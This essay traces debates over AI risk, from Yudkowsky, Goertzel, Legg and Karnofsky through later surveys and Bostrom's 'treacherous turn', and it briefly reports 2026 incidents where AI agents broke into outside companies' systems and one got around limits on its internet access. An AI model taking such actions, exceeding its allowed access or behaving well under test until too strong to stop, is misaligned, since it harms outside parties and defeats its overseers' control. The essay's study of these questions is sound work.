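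A safety case also stops applying when the system or its surroundings change, so it can't do what Yudkowsky wanted from a proof. An AI that rewrote itself a billion times would need either a new case whenever a change affected the argument or one argument that covered all the changes in advance.

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which applies safety cases to the period before a model is finished. The break-in by OpenAI's agents two months earlier had happened during an evaluation, so a safety case limited to customers' use of a product would not have covered it. But nobody can test a model before training it, so a case for starting a training run has to rely on the controls around the run and on evidence from earlier models, which may not behave like the new one.

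## Theory first or experiment first

In the 2000s, the institute's writers wanted to solve Friendliness on paper before anyone built an AGI, a policy of "theory first". They had no earlier models to study, whereas OpenAI can at least look for evidence in its earlier models before a training run. Goertzel and Legg preferred "experiment first", which means building limited systems and learning from them how to make later ones safe.

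Knowing how dangerous AGI is doesn't settle whether theory or experiment should come first. Legg accepted much of the danger but still didn't want to wait for a safety theory, because he thought it would come too late.

### The exchange of 2008

In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg described Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He objected to the delay and argued that people who theorize without a concrete design would probably miss important things.

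Aircraft engineers learned how quickly fatigue could crack a pressurised cabin from the wreckage of two Comet airliners that broke up in the air in 1954. They had not predicted this from theory alone. But Yudkowsky expected that nobody would survive the equivalent accident with an AGI to learn from it.

Yudkowsky denied that Friendliness and AGI were separate jobs. "FAI problems are AGI problems", he answered, but ones where the researcher has ruled out large classes of designs as unstable. He argued that doing the right thing is the AI itself, so a programmer can't add it as a module. He had already worked out a handful of basic problems and noticed that other builders planned to proceed without understanding even those.

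He compared the task to climbing a sheer wall whose height doesn't depend on the climber's skill. He advised researchers to ignore their rivals and the time pressure completely, because those who keep watching their rivals will start hoping that a slightly lower wall will do. That advice may help people understand a problem, but it doesn't help them decide when to stop studying it and build.

Legg replied that Yudkowsky had not refuted his point. He argued that the institute was unlikely to come first because it was one small group among many, and was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Another reader added "then we're all doomed" as the conclusion of Legg's argument.

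Vladimir Nesov objected that beating other projects matters only if you can offer something better than they can. He told Legg that there is no point in carrying out a plan faster unless you know it leads to a good outcome. A project that intends to launch only a Friendly AI can't speed up by leaving out the Friendliness, since it would then be working towards the disaster it wanted to prevent.

Legg thought he could, because his AI would at least be less deadly than a careless builder's. Nesov accepted such reasoning in an emergency, as his remark about a plan with a 1% chance shows. But he had italicized the word "know", and he explained years later that he meant to exclude plans like "maybe it'll work, dunno". They therefore disagreed mainly about whether builders can know that a half-understood design has any chance of success.

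One commenter mocked the theory-first approach by saying he would write the Great American Novel by thinking all his life about how to write a novel, and then writing it. Nick Tarleton replied that this sounded a lot better once you remembered that a bad novel could destroy the world. Goertzel said that studying AGI because you don't yet know enough to build one was already commonly called theoretical AI research, and that plenty of academics did it.

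Two later readers disagreed about whether another group could use the theory. Kingreaper hoped that if Yudkowsky finished his theory while another group was finishing an AGI, they could combine the two. VAuroch thought a sufficiently robust solution would already be an AGI. An arithmetic overflow could raise the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10^-3 to 10^50, so a safety guarantee would have to cover the code and hardware as well as the mathematics. If VAuroch was right, the theorists would have to build AGI themselves before anyone else did.

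### How long a careful project should wait

Another commenter, Yvain, argued that Yudkowsky should continue his research only as long as he was confident of beating his competitors. Yvain reasoned that even an AI Yudkowsky coded right away, with an incomplete theory, would be more likely to be Friendly than one built by a competitor who had never considered the matter. Since Yudkowsky had been doing the research for years and showed no sign of stopping, Yvain concluded that Yudkowsky must have a very low opinion of his competitors.

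Carl Shulman accepted that a builder may cut back on precautions when a rival is more reckless, but warned that people apply this reasoning in a biased way. Suppose two equally careful projects each face a 20% risk of disaster if they spend another year on checks, and 30% if they skip the year. Each wrongly believes the other's AI would carry a 60% risk. If both take the extra year, each has an even chance of finishing first, so each estimates the overall risk at 40%. Each thinks it can lower that risk to 30% by skipping the year and making sure it finishes first. Both therefore skip it, and the actual risk rises from 20% to 30%.

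Two years later, in the LessWrong thread on Goertzel's essay, the commenter who saw danger at both extremes of rigour described the relation between rigour and danger as a U-shaped curve. He complained that people who defended the institute's approach talked about the probability of success and ignored how long it would take.

A simple model with invented numbers produces such a curve. A careless rival has a 10% chance of finishing in any given year, and its AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The careful project starts with the same 90% risk. In the "gradual" version, its risk halves with every two years of safety research. In the "wall" version, the research does nothing until year ten, when the theory is complete and the risk drops to the level the gradual version has reached by then.

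| Years of research before building | Rival finishes first | Total risk, gradual version | Total risk, wall version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 34% | 46% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 79% | 79% |

If safety improves gradually as the theory develops, the project should build after about four years, and insisting on the full theory makes things worse. If safety requires the full theory, building early gains nothing, and the project should work for ten years even though it will probably lose. Legg and Yvain reasoned as if safety improves gradually, while Yudkowsky and Nesov more or less assumed that it requires the full theory. Tim Tyler thought it was common sense that some outcomes are better than others across a range, and worried that people who treat the problem as pass-or-fail will gamble on a pass.

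Timing alone doesn't help much in either version, because the rival stays just as dangerous. If the careful project could halve the rival's risk, for example by publishing what it learns, the total risk after four years would fall from 46% to about 30%. A reader named Will Sawin saw this in 2010. He wanted the whole AGI community to move in a direction where the best research was also compatible with Friendliness, and asked how to bring that about.

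### Hibbard's political objection

Hibbard had told the institute in December 2005 that it could not avoid politics. He read Yudkowsky's paper on extrapolated volition as advice to stay out of political fights over AI design, since well-meaning and ill-meaning designers were equally likely to produce an unfriendly AI. That meant a good outcome depended on the institute building AI before anyone else, which Hibbard found hard to imagine when its competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

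Even if the institute came first, Hibbard expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and found the government trying to suppress his work. The example is too weak to support Hibbard's prediction, as he partly admitted, because researchers have since published a great deal of work on cryptography and the government largely gave up trying to stop them.

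Hibbard also pointed to a gap in the institute's plan. If its AI found no wish that humanity shared and declined to create a superintelligent mind, other people could still create one by other means. He thought the institute's followers would probably lose if they went into politics to stop this, because voters would be getting enormous benefits from ever more intelligent machines.

That last prediction is a stronger argument against outright bans than against regulation, and Hibbard wanted the public to have a say in the machines' values. He was right about the money, since the companies that came to lead the field have spent far more than any group funded by $100,000 matching drives could have raised.

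### Goertzel's programme

Goertzel set out his alternative in the 2010 essay, which the futurist think tank IEET also published. It has four steps:

1. Build some early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, video game characters, and robot maids and butlers.
2. Study them empirically, looking at their ethics as well as their thinking.
3. Work towards a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics from the experimental results together with conceptual arguments.
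4. Decide collectively, as humanity, what to do next.

He left the last step open. People might build a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and stop AGI or other technologies from going wrong. In any case, they would know far more than anyone did in 2010. He believed that most AI researchers and futurists implicitly agreed with something like this path, and that only someone who expected a robot butler to undergo a hard takeoff would object to the first step.

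He conceded that early systems might be misused, and that nasty people might rush from them to a superhuman AGI that did harm of its own accord. He wanted people to protect against both dangers but didn't explain how.

The fourth step also fits badly with his claim a few paragraphs later that the race was "not going to voluntarily halt", whatever he or any critic of technology did. If that is true, a pause is not really an option, and humanity will learn from the early systems that it ought to stop but will be unable to. The Nanny might solve this problem by enforcing the halt. But an AI that can prevent everybody on Earth from building another AI must already be extremely powerful and have the right goals, so its builders would need most of the theory that the institute wanted.

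The commenter in the LessWrong thread who wanted confined AIs to design a Friendly one was trying to combine the advantages of both policies. He reckoned that if a few dozen clever people could solve Friendliness in a few decades, a few dozen AIs with IQs between 180 and 220 could do it in a year or so. When asked how he would limit their IQs, he said he had no idea how to do it for other people's AIs, and that he would limit his own by keeping them from running their own improvements.

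His proposal required AIs clever enough to find the proof but not clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody knew whether any level of ability met both conditions. Still, it had an advantage over trusting the AIs' judgement, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

Another commenter imagined millions of copies of Yudkowsky's brain running at a thousand times normal speed and improving their own code, which could bring about a singularity in a week. Asked why the copies shouldn't design a provably Friendly AI first, he answered that people were dying every day and that other copied minds with worse intentions might be competing. About two million people would die during a two-week delay, but at that speed each copy would gain 38 years to think, so only the race with competitors gives the copies a strong reason to hurry.

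### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky (2012), who had evaluated the Singularity Institute as a possible recipient of donations, made the best-known attack on the theory-first approach. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he argued that the institute's approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development. He thought its work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be to raise the risk of extinction.

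Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AGI with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance of catastrophe at over 90% if the institute then switched the AGI on. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who had noted that even after decades of practice, cryptographers keep publishing security proofs that contain mistakes or define "security" wrongly. Karnofsky added that the AGI might also have a flawed picture of the world, that the flaw might not show until the AGI had already changed a great deal, and that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

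He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%. The objection is still awkward for the institute, because it applies the institute's own premise, that a small error is fatal, to the institute's theory.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Google Maps compares routes, scores them and shows the best one. If the user doesn't like it, nothing happens, and the program has no reason to trick anybody into taking it. In his description, both kinds of program first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, using a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives.

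He thought an AGI could work in the same way, and that it would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. It could help people design a Friendly agent and test the design, and would probably make all earlier work on Friendliness obsolete. The idea came out of a conversation with Jaan Tallinn that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour departed from what its builders expected, though he granted that nobody could tell so far in advance how useful such tools would be.

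Some people had told Karnofsky that builders would choose agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that a programmer who let an agent loose to gain power would be ignoring conventional caution, and would have no more reason to slow down for a theory of Friendliness. He saw security as the remedy for such a person. This is a strong point against relying on theory alone, but it leaves out hurried builders who would still use a safety method if it took little enough extra time and effort.

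Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump to AGI. He thought ordinary tools might first change the world so much that a theory from 2012 would no longer apply, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also noted that programmers often can't separate intelligence from helpfulness. They judged Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by whether it helped people, so succeeding at AI might also produce something like Friendliness.

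Much of the rest of Karnofsky's critique concerned the institute itself. He saw few impressive endorsements and little effort to test its own abilities, and he pointed to a 2009 theft of $118,803, 22% of that year's budget. Muehlhauser read a draft and told him that his complaints were generally either correct or not yet answered clearly in the institute's writing. Muehlhauser put the point about tools in the second group.

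### Yudkowsky's reply on tools

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that "just show me the plan" is simple to say in English but hard to specify for a program, because somebody has to define a good report. If the program is scored on how accurate the user's beliefs end up, it may find odd ways to make them accurate. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which makes the report true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

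People also can't check most of the answers they would want from such a machine. If it prints a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, even experts may be unable to confirm how the protein will fold. After the first dozen such answers, the user is trusting the machine without checking its output. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require nearly the same specialists as building a safe agent.

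He also denied that tools were the natural form of software. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programmers leave the human out when getting human advice is more trouble than it is worth. He also listed well-known researchers who had each proposed some other obvious solution, to show that the institute had not been negligent for not discussing this one.

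Some readers thought his point that tools have problems too did not answer Karnofsky's suggestion that the institute look into tools as a possibly safer kind of AI. Muehlhauser thought the first objection depended on the second, presumably because the danger of a Friendly agent counts against building one only if there is something safer to build.

Language models have since borne out part of each man's view. They began much as Karnofsky imagined, producing text that a person had to read and act on, and they were useful long before they were superhuman. But he had distinguished programs that report the best action from programs that carry it out, and a few lines of code can turn the first kind into the second. Companies soon connected their models to browsers and command lines because customers wanted the work done. By the summer of 2026, agents built this way had broken into outside companies'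 systems.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky gave up much of his scepticism within four years. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had assumed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying but weren't bothering to state them. The difference between tools and agents had seemed a likely one. He came to doubt that the experts had such a reason as he got to know the field and saw how its members received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico. He had changed his view of the risk, but this did not mean he accepted that theory should come first.

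Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where, according to Clearer Thinking, he focuses on designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that if everyone who worried about AI risk left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because others would eagerly fill the gap. He rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where they all want to slow down but are afraid to, because he says many of them don't want to slow down at all.

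Karnofsky, who works for one of the competitors, is making the argument Legg made in 2008. Nesov's reply still applies, because a careful company at the front helps only if it makes the outcome better, rather than just bringing it sooner. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible but still gives roughly even odds of things going well.

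### What developers did

The companies built AI systems first and then studied safety on them. They carried out Goertzel's first two steps, but with chatbots and programming assistants instead of artificial toddlers. The results support Legg's suspicion that theory without a design would miss things, since nobody had predicted from general principles that a model trained to write insecure code would start praising the enslavement of humans. The third step is far from complete, because researchers have many findings about particular models but no solid theory of how an AGI will behave.

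The closest thing to a proposal for the fourth step, a collective decision, came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. The statement applies theory first only to the last and most dangerous stage, and it requires consensus rather than the proof Yudkowsky had wanted. Someone who followed Goertzel's programme up to its fourth step could sign it.

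Anthropic had meanwhile tried a compromise. Under its scaling policy, it would keep building, test each model, and pause if its safeguards weren't adequate for what the tests showed. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule Yvain proposed in 2008. It may be the best rule for a single company in the gradual version of the race, but when several companies are nearly level, none has a large enough lead to be required to pause.

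Companies paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their agents attacked outside systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, announced on 18 August, and a hold on its largest planned run that lasted until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

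These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. But they were partial, and the companies stopped to repair the controls around their systems, not to work out a theory of Friendliness. Such repairs take weeks, so a company can pause for them without falling behind its competitors, whereas the theory might take decades.

Some of the companies' leaders now say they want everyone to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. So Karnofsky was right that some competitors don't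 want to slow down, but others sound like they are in the dilemma he rejects.

The US government has not taken up the idea of a slowdown. At the end of September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On September 29, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, the US had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence. The two governments are due to talk again by November.

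## How the early AI safety communities received the claim

In 2010, the audience for the strong claim was mostly LessWrong readers, some of whom also gave money to the Singularity Institute. Few companies or governments had heard of it. That August, Alexander Kruel, a German donor who wrote under the name XiXiDu, asked the other readers whether he should believe the institute's claims.

### A donor asks for evidence

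Kruel could follow many of the arguments on LessWrong but couldn't tell how far to trust them. They seemed to depend on estimates that depended on other estimates, which he called a "castle in the air", and he wanted to see the probabilities and the data behind them. He worried that people were donating considerable sums although nobody outside the institute had checked its reasoning. He also wondered why Yudkowsky was almost alone. If the danger was that great, he thought, people like Vinge, Hanson and Kurzweil should have been using all their influence to warn the world, or giving the institute everything they had.

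The post drew more than 600 comments. Yudkowsky replied that a donor should multiply the good each charity would do by the chance that its claims are true, then give everything to the charity with the highest result. This is reasonable advice for a small donor, but Kruel couldn't follow it without the probability he was asking for.

Yudkowsky also argued that the institute's main predictions were "antipredictions", which sound bold only because people start from a mistaken picture. Betting that a stranger's birthday isn't the third of June is safe, and seems bold only to someone who had a reason to expect that date. Yudkowsky thought it was equally safe to say that an AI won't happen to think at human speed, or that most possible minds are unfriendly. He had written the long essays mainly to answer people's reasons for expecting otherwise.

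One reader objected that these were antipredictions only for someone who pictured AIs as the metal men of science fiction. The objection seems right to me about friendliness, because engineers don't pick minds at random, whereas birthdays are more or less random.

Another reader asked whether Yudkowsky was so sure of each step in his chain of reasoning that the probabilities, multiplied together, were still close to one. If he had a web of arguments instead of a chain, the reader said, specific references would help more than advice to read the whole site. Yudkowsky suspected that Kruel hadn't done the reading. When Kruel mentioned that the science-fiction writer Charles Stross didn't seem worried, Yudkowsky answered that anyone who hadn't noticed that Stross "isn't in our league" would naturally distrust the institute.

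The supporters who answered Kruel were often less confident than he expected. A donor called Rain thought unfriendly AI was far more likely than Friendly AI, much as randomly chosen matter is more likely to form useless clumps than a laptop. Rain also thought the institute would very likely fail, but gave it money because nobody else seemed to be working on the problem without commercial goals. When Kruel kept asking for references, Rain replied that Kruel just wanted a brochure.

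Another supporter said that no sane person would run an experiment that might destroy the world, so Kruel would have to judge the argument by its logic and by what he knew of physics. This is true of extinction itself, but people can safely test some of the premises, such as whether a program trained on examples learns the concept its trainers had in mind. The institute wasn't running such tests in 2010.

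### The institute's manner

Kruel kept donating, but another LessWrong user, a graduate student in pure mathematics, wanted donors to stop for a while. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), the student argued that Yudkowsky was putting people off the subject of existential risk, and wrote that most of the clever people they knew who had heard of him didn't find him credible. The student quoted Yudkowsky saying that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and Marcello Herreshoff would have the job of recognising another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one turned up.

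The student thought the institute might be increasing the danger, because people who dislike a speaker tend to dislike his cause as well. Donors, the student argued, should withhold their money until the staff took more care. Carl Shulman accepted that the institute had done some harm of this kind but thought its overall effect was good. The student understood Vassar to think that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much use.

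The student partly retracted the post in February 2014, writing that it had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. The student still considered the concerns legitimate, but thought they mattered less than they had seemed to at the time and no longer applied to MIRI.

The evidence was thin because it came from one person's acquaintances, but the first commenter, a newcomer, described the same reaction. Reading LessWrong had convinced the commenter that people should take the risks from technology much more seriously, but the commenter kept noticing things that looked crankish. The worst was a recent dispute in which a contributor named Roko had left the site after harsh treatment.

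Commenters then compared the community with published checklists for recognising a cult. One found that it came nowhere near matching. Another concluded that it was probably a cult, but someone who rechecked the same items decided that it probably wasn't. A different reader was reassured that more critics kept appearing once one person had started criticising.

Kruel had treated the silence of well-known scientists as evidence against the institute. That inference is weaker if they stayed away because of how Yudkowsky talked, since they may never have considered his argument. The way he talked has no bearing on whether the strong claim is true.

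### Goertzel's readers

On 10 October 2010 Goertzel published a $25 million budget for an "AGI toddler", which called for about 33 people for five years. That same month, a post about his project drew the hostile comments that provoked his essay on the Scary Idea. The most extreme comment likened going ahead to the Holocaust. Goertzel wrote that there were a bunch of others, and that more people sent him the same message privately.

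Goertzel was careful not to blame the institute's staff for this. He thought the person who made the Holocaust comment probably had no direct connection with the institute. In 2012 he again distinguished the institute's principals, with whom he was on friendly terms, from the "zealots" who told him that the institute had proved OpenCog would kill all humans if it reached human level. The institute had published no such proof. Goertzel also thought that only a small part of the futurist community believed the Scary Idea, and he was glad, because he expected the idea to do harm if it spread.

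When Kruel pointed LessWrong readers to the essay, they disagreed about whether the argument already existed in writing. One reader was puzzled that Goertzel had felt he needed to construct it, because his version was "completely congruent" with what the site had been publishing. The same reader thought Goertzel's gradual approach to AGI sounded reasonable, so a reader could recognise the argument without accepting it. Another was shocked that someone as clever as Goertzel, who had surely read the relevant essays, needed it spelled out.

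One critic said that if the institute had a clear statement of its argument, somebody could post a single link to it. The best candidates were Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, which ran to 44 pages and covered much else, and *What I Think, If Not Why*, which, as its title indicates, leaves out the reasons. Others posted a collection of links. The critic had already read nearly all of them, but complained that most people never would and that the community would therefore declare those people unfit to judge. He suggested that the institute recruit an opponent to write the case against its argument alongside the case for it.

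By October 31, two days after the essay appeared, one participant had concluded that no such document existed. He noticed that most of the others were now saying that people should care a lot about a disaster even if it was unlikely, because it would be devastating, and he found this easier to defend. A supporter added that with astronomical stakes, even a weak belief in catastrophe calls for drastic actions, and somebody replied that the Unabomber had also taken drastic actions.

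People who had begun by defending the strong claim were now defending the cautionary one, which Goertzel already accepted.

One critic wondered why people who were 75% certain of annihilation kept inviting the builders of AGI to their conferences. A defender answered that a campaign to ban the research would make bitter enemies of AI academics and companies, who could do most to reduce the risk. This explains how someone could sincerely hold the strong claim and still be polite to Goertzel in public.

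The thread can't show what most readers of LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky had founded, believed, since only a small minority of them wrote in it. Yvain's 2012 survey of the site, which nearly 1,200 people filled in, is a better guide. He asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. About 23% chose an engineered pandemic, while about 14% chose unfriendly AI, slightly fewer than chose environmental collapse. Some respondents may have chosen another disaster because they expected AGI to arrive too late to kill anyone by 2100.

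### What the institute conceded

When Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute in 2011, he told them he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly AI would be enormously valuable if somebody could build it in time. But he doubted that the institute had the right people or the right approach. Many impressive people spoke at its Summits, but few endorsed both its mission and its ability to carry it out.

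The staff told Karnofsky about Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and concluded that there wasn't one. Tallinn then became a donor. Karnofsky also wanted other evidence, such as patents or products that people would pay for. The staff said that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI might cause the disaster they wanted to prevent. He answered that anyone with rare insight into AGI should be able to earn money and respect from something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation.

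The reply about secrecy is consistent with the strong claim, but the secrecy also left outsiders with little to judge the institute by. Karnofsky would have struggled to tell whether it was withholding important results or had none.

People had told him that he should support the institute even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a variant of Pascal's wager in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The staff agreed with him and said that they didn't defend the institute that way, though others might. The institute therefore had to argue for a substantial probability of disaster and a reasonable chance that it could help, rather than rely on the stakes alone as some people in the LessWrong thread had done.

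Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was still unresolved when he and Muehlhauser began their published dialogue in January 2012. Goertzel said in it that Michael Anissimov, who worked at the institute, had promised after the 2010 essay to write a rigorous case for the Scary Idea but never did. Muehlhauser said, "I have the same complaint." He wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper on the singularity ten years earlier, and suspected that without Chalmers everyone would still be waiting for such a paper.

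Goertzel replied that Muehlhauser had understated his complaint, because some of the institute's central positions seemed to him almost certainly wrong. He suspected that its researchers would find huge holes in the Scary Idea if they tried to write out the argument, and that they might already know this. He had no evidence for that suspicion. Muehlhauser said that he was busy running the institute and was writing papers on the basics as fast as he could, which is at least as likely an explanation.

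Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine could have a stupid goal. Their example was an AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought the goal was stupid only by human standards and that the AI would have no reason to give it up. Goertzel suspected that nobody could build such a machine. He expected real minds to rely partly on unconscious processes, because working everything out from an explicit goal takes a great deal of computing. As those processes interacted with the world, he thought, they would gradually move the mind away from goals like this one.

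He admitted that he couldn't prove it, but pointed out that the institute had no rigorous argument for the opposite view, even though it paid people to think about such things. That is a fair answer to anyone who calls catastrophe highly likely. It is less reassuring to anyone deciding whether to build an AGI, because an AI whose goals drift away from making Mickey Mouse images could also drift away from kindness.

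Goertzel also rejected Omohundro's argument about drives. He thought it would hold for a population of AIs competing for resources but not for other arrangements, such as a network of minds with less individuality. I think he was only partly right. Competition would favour AIs that protect themselves and collect resources, but the paperclip AI has reasons to do both even without rivals.

A more general disagreement about reasoning lay behind all this. Muehlhauser treated probability theory as the ideal that any good thinker approximates. Goertzel used it in his own software but saw no proof that it was the best method for a mind with limited computing power, and he thought many LessWrong readers would gain more from improving their empathy than their rationality. One reader came away thinking much less of Goertzel as a careful thinker about AI. Another thought the two men agreed about the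 danger and disagreed mainly about whether the institute could do anything about it.

### Academic opinion

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, had looked into such worries in 2008 and 2009. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel of leading researchers, who met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The chairs' interim report that August described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

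The panellists wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex programs, and some of them wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". They therefore supported some of the research that people worried about AI would want, though they shared little of the worry. The report is short and barely explains why the panel was sceptical. It is good evidence of what prominent researchers thought in 2009, but weaker evidence that they had found a mistake in Yudkowsky's argument.

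Chalmers's paper gave philosophers and scientists a clearer argument to respond to. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on it in 2012, and they varied widely. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought Chalmers had missed the difference between processing information and understanding it. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, did not think Chalmers had made the case that machines would go on to become vastly superhuman. Hanson expected minds to become much more capable, but saw the resulting conflicts as the familiar kind between generations.

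Some contributors treated the danger as real. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, worked out how to confine an AI, and Goertzel contributed his paper on the AI Nanny. But many commentaries dealt with consciousness or copying human minds into computers. Since Chalmers had not defended the strong claim, his critics had no particular reason to discuss it.

By then Kruel had started asking experts directly. From 2011 to 2013 he wrote to computer scientists and others and published their answers on LessWrong and his own site. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the final version of his questionnaire, which includes a question very close to the strong claim. Kruel asked for the probability of human extinction within 100 years, given that somebody creates an AI that can modify itself and isn't provably non-dangerous. I know of no earlier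 survey that made this condition part of the question.

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports that most of the 37 people Kruel interviewed appeared to find extinction from human-level AI implausible. An exact count would mean little, because Kruel revised his questions along the way and not everybody answered with numbers. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI at Stanford, put the chance of extinction this century from badly made AI at 0.01%. Shane Legg, who called AI his number one risk for the century, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

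The experts were calm even though many of them didn't think AGI was far away. Among those who answered Kruel's question about dates in full, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. But Kruel chose whom to write to, and those people chose whether to reply, so the respondents may not have been typical of AI researchers. A few, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, weren't AI researchers.

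Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a more systematic survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 people replied. On average they gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. The average was 8% among the most-cited AI researchers who replied and 24% among people who had attended the AGI conference in Oxford. All of these averages are far below "highly likely". Goertzel had helped to start the series that the Oxford conference belonged to, so the 24% may mean that his own colleagues were the most worried. However, the organisers had combined the conference with a meeting on the effects of AGI, which would have attracted worried people.

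### The argument in print

The institute's supporters eventually published something like what Kruel and Goertzel had asked for. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) argues that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. It adds that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one could do enormous good.

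When Muehlhauser offered this paper as a basis for discussion, Goertzel found it mostly agreeable and a bit dull. He called it "plain vanilla Singularitarianism" and observed that it doesn't try to argue for the Scary Idea. He was right, since the paper's last claim is only a warning, as the word "could" shows.

A companion paper by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2012), comes closer to defending the fragility premise. They imagine a genie of unlimited power that will carry out any moral theory to the letter, and they show that one familiar theory after another would lead it to do something horrible. A genie told to maximise pleasure, for example, might convert the universe into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure for its size. This is a good argument against programming in a simple theory, but it has less force against Goertzel, who didn't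 want to program in a theory at all.

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk first appeared as a MIRI report in 2013, and a physics journal published it at the end of 2014. It briefly summarizes the arguments for danger, then reviews proposed remedies such as regulating research, confining AGIs, and designing them with safe goals. The survey was valuable because it put dozens of scattered proposals, including Goertzel's, in one place, where academics could find and cite them. It treats the risk as serious enough to justify the effort, which again requires only the cautionary claim.

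Goertzel and Pitt had meanwhile argued for a middle course. They denied that, without a guarantee of safety, humanity had to either throttle AGI research or plunge recklessly into the unknown.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came closest to the single document the critics had wanted. In a chapter on whether the default outcome is doom, he combines the orthogonality thesis and Omohundro's point about resources with the idea that the first superintelligence may be able to take control of the world before it has a rival. He also gives the name "treacherous turn" to the danger that an unfriendly AI will behave well in tests until it is too strong to stop.

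Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) goes well beyond his papers of 2002 and 2003. But he presents existential catastrophe as a plausible default without saying how probable it is, and he warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong. Goertzel still objected, in a 2015 article on Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that their formal arguments showed at most that terrible outcomes were possible, and that people then discussed the arguments as though they had shown such outcomes to be likely. He had made the same complaint in 2010.

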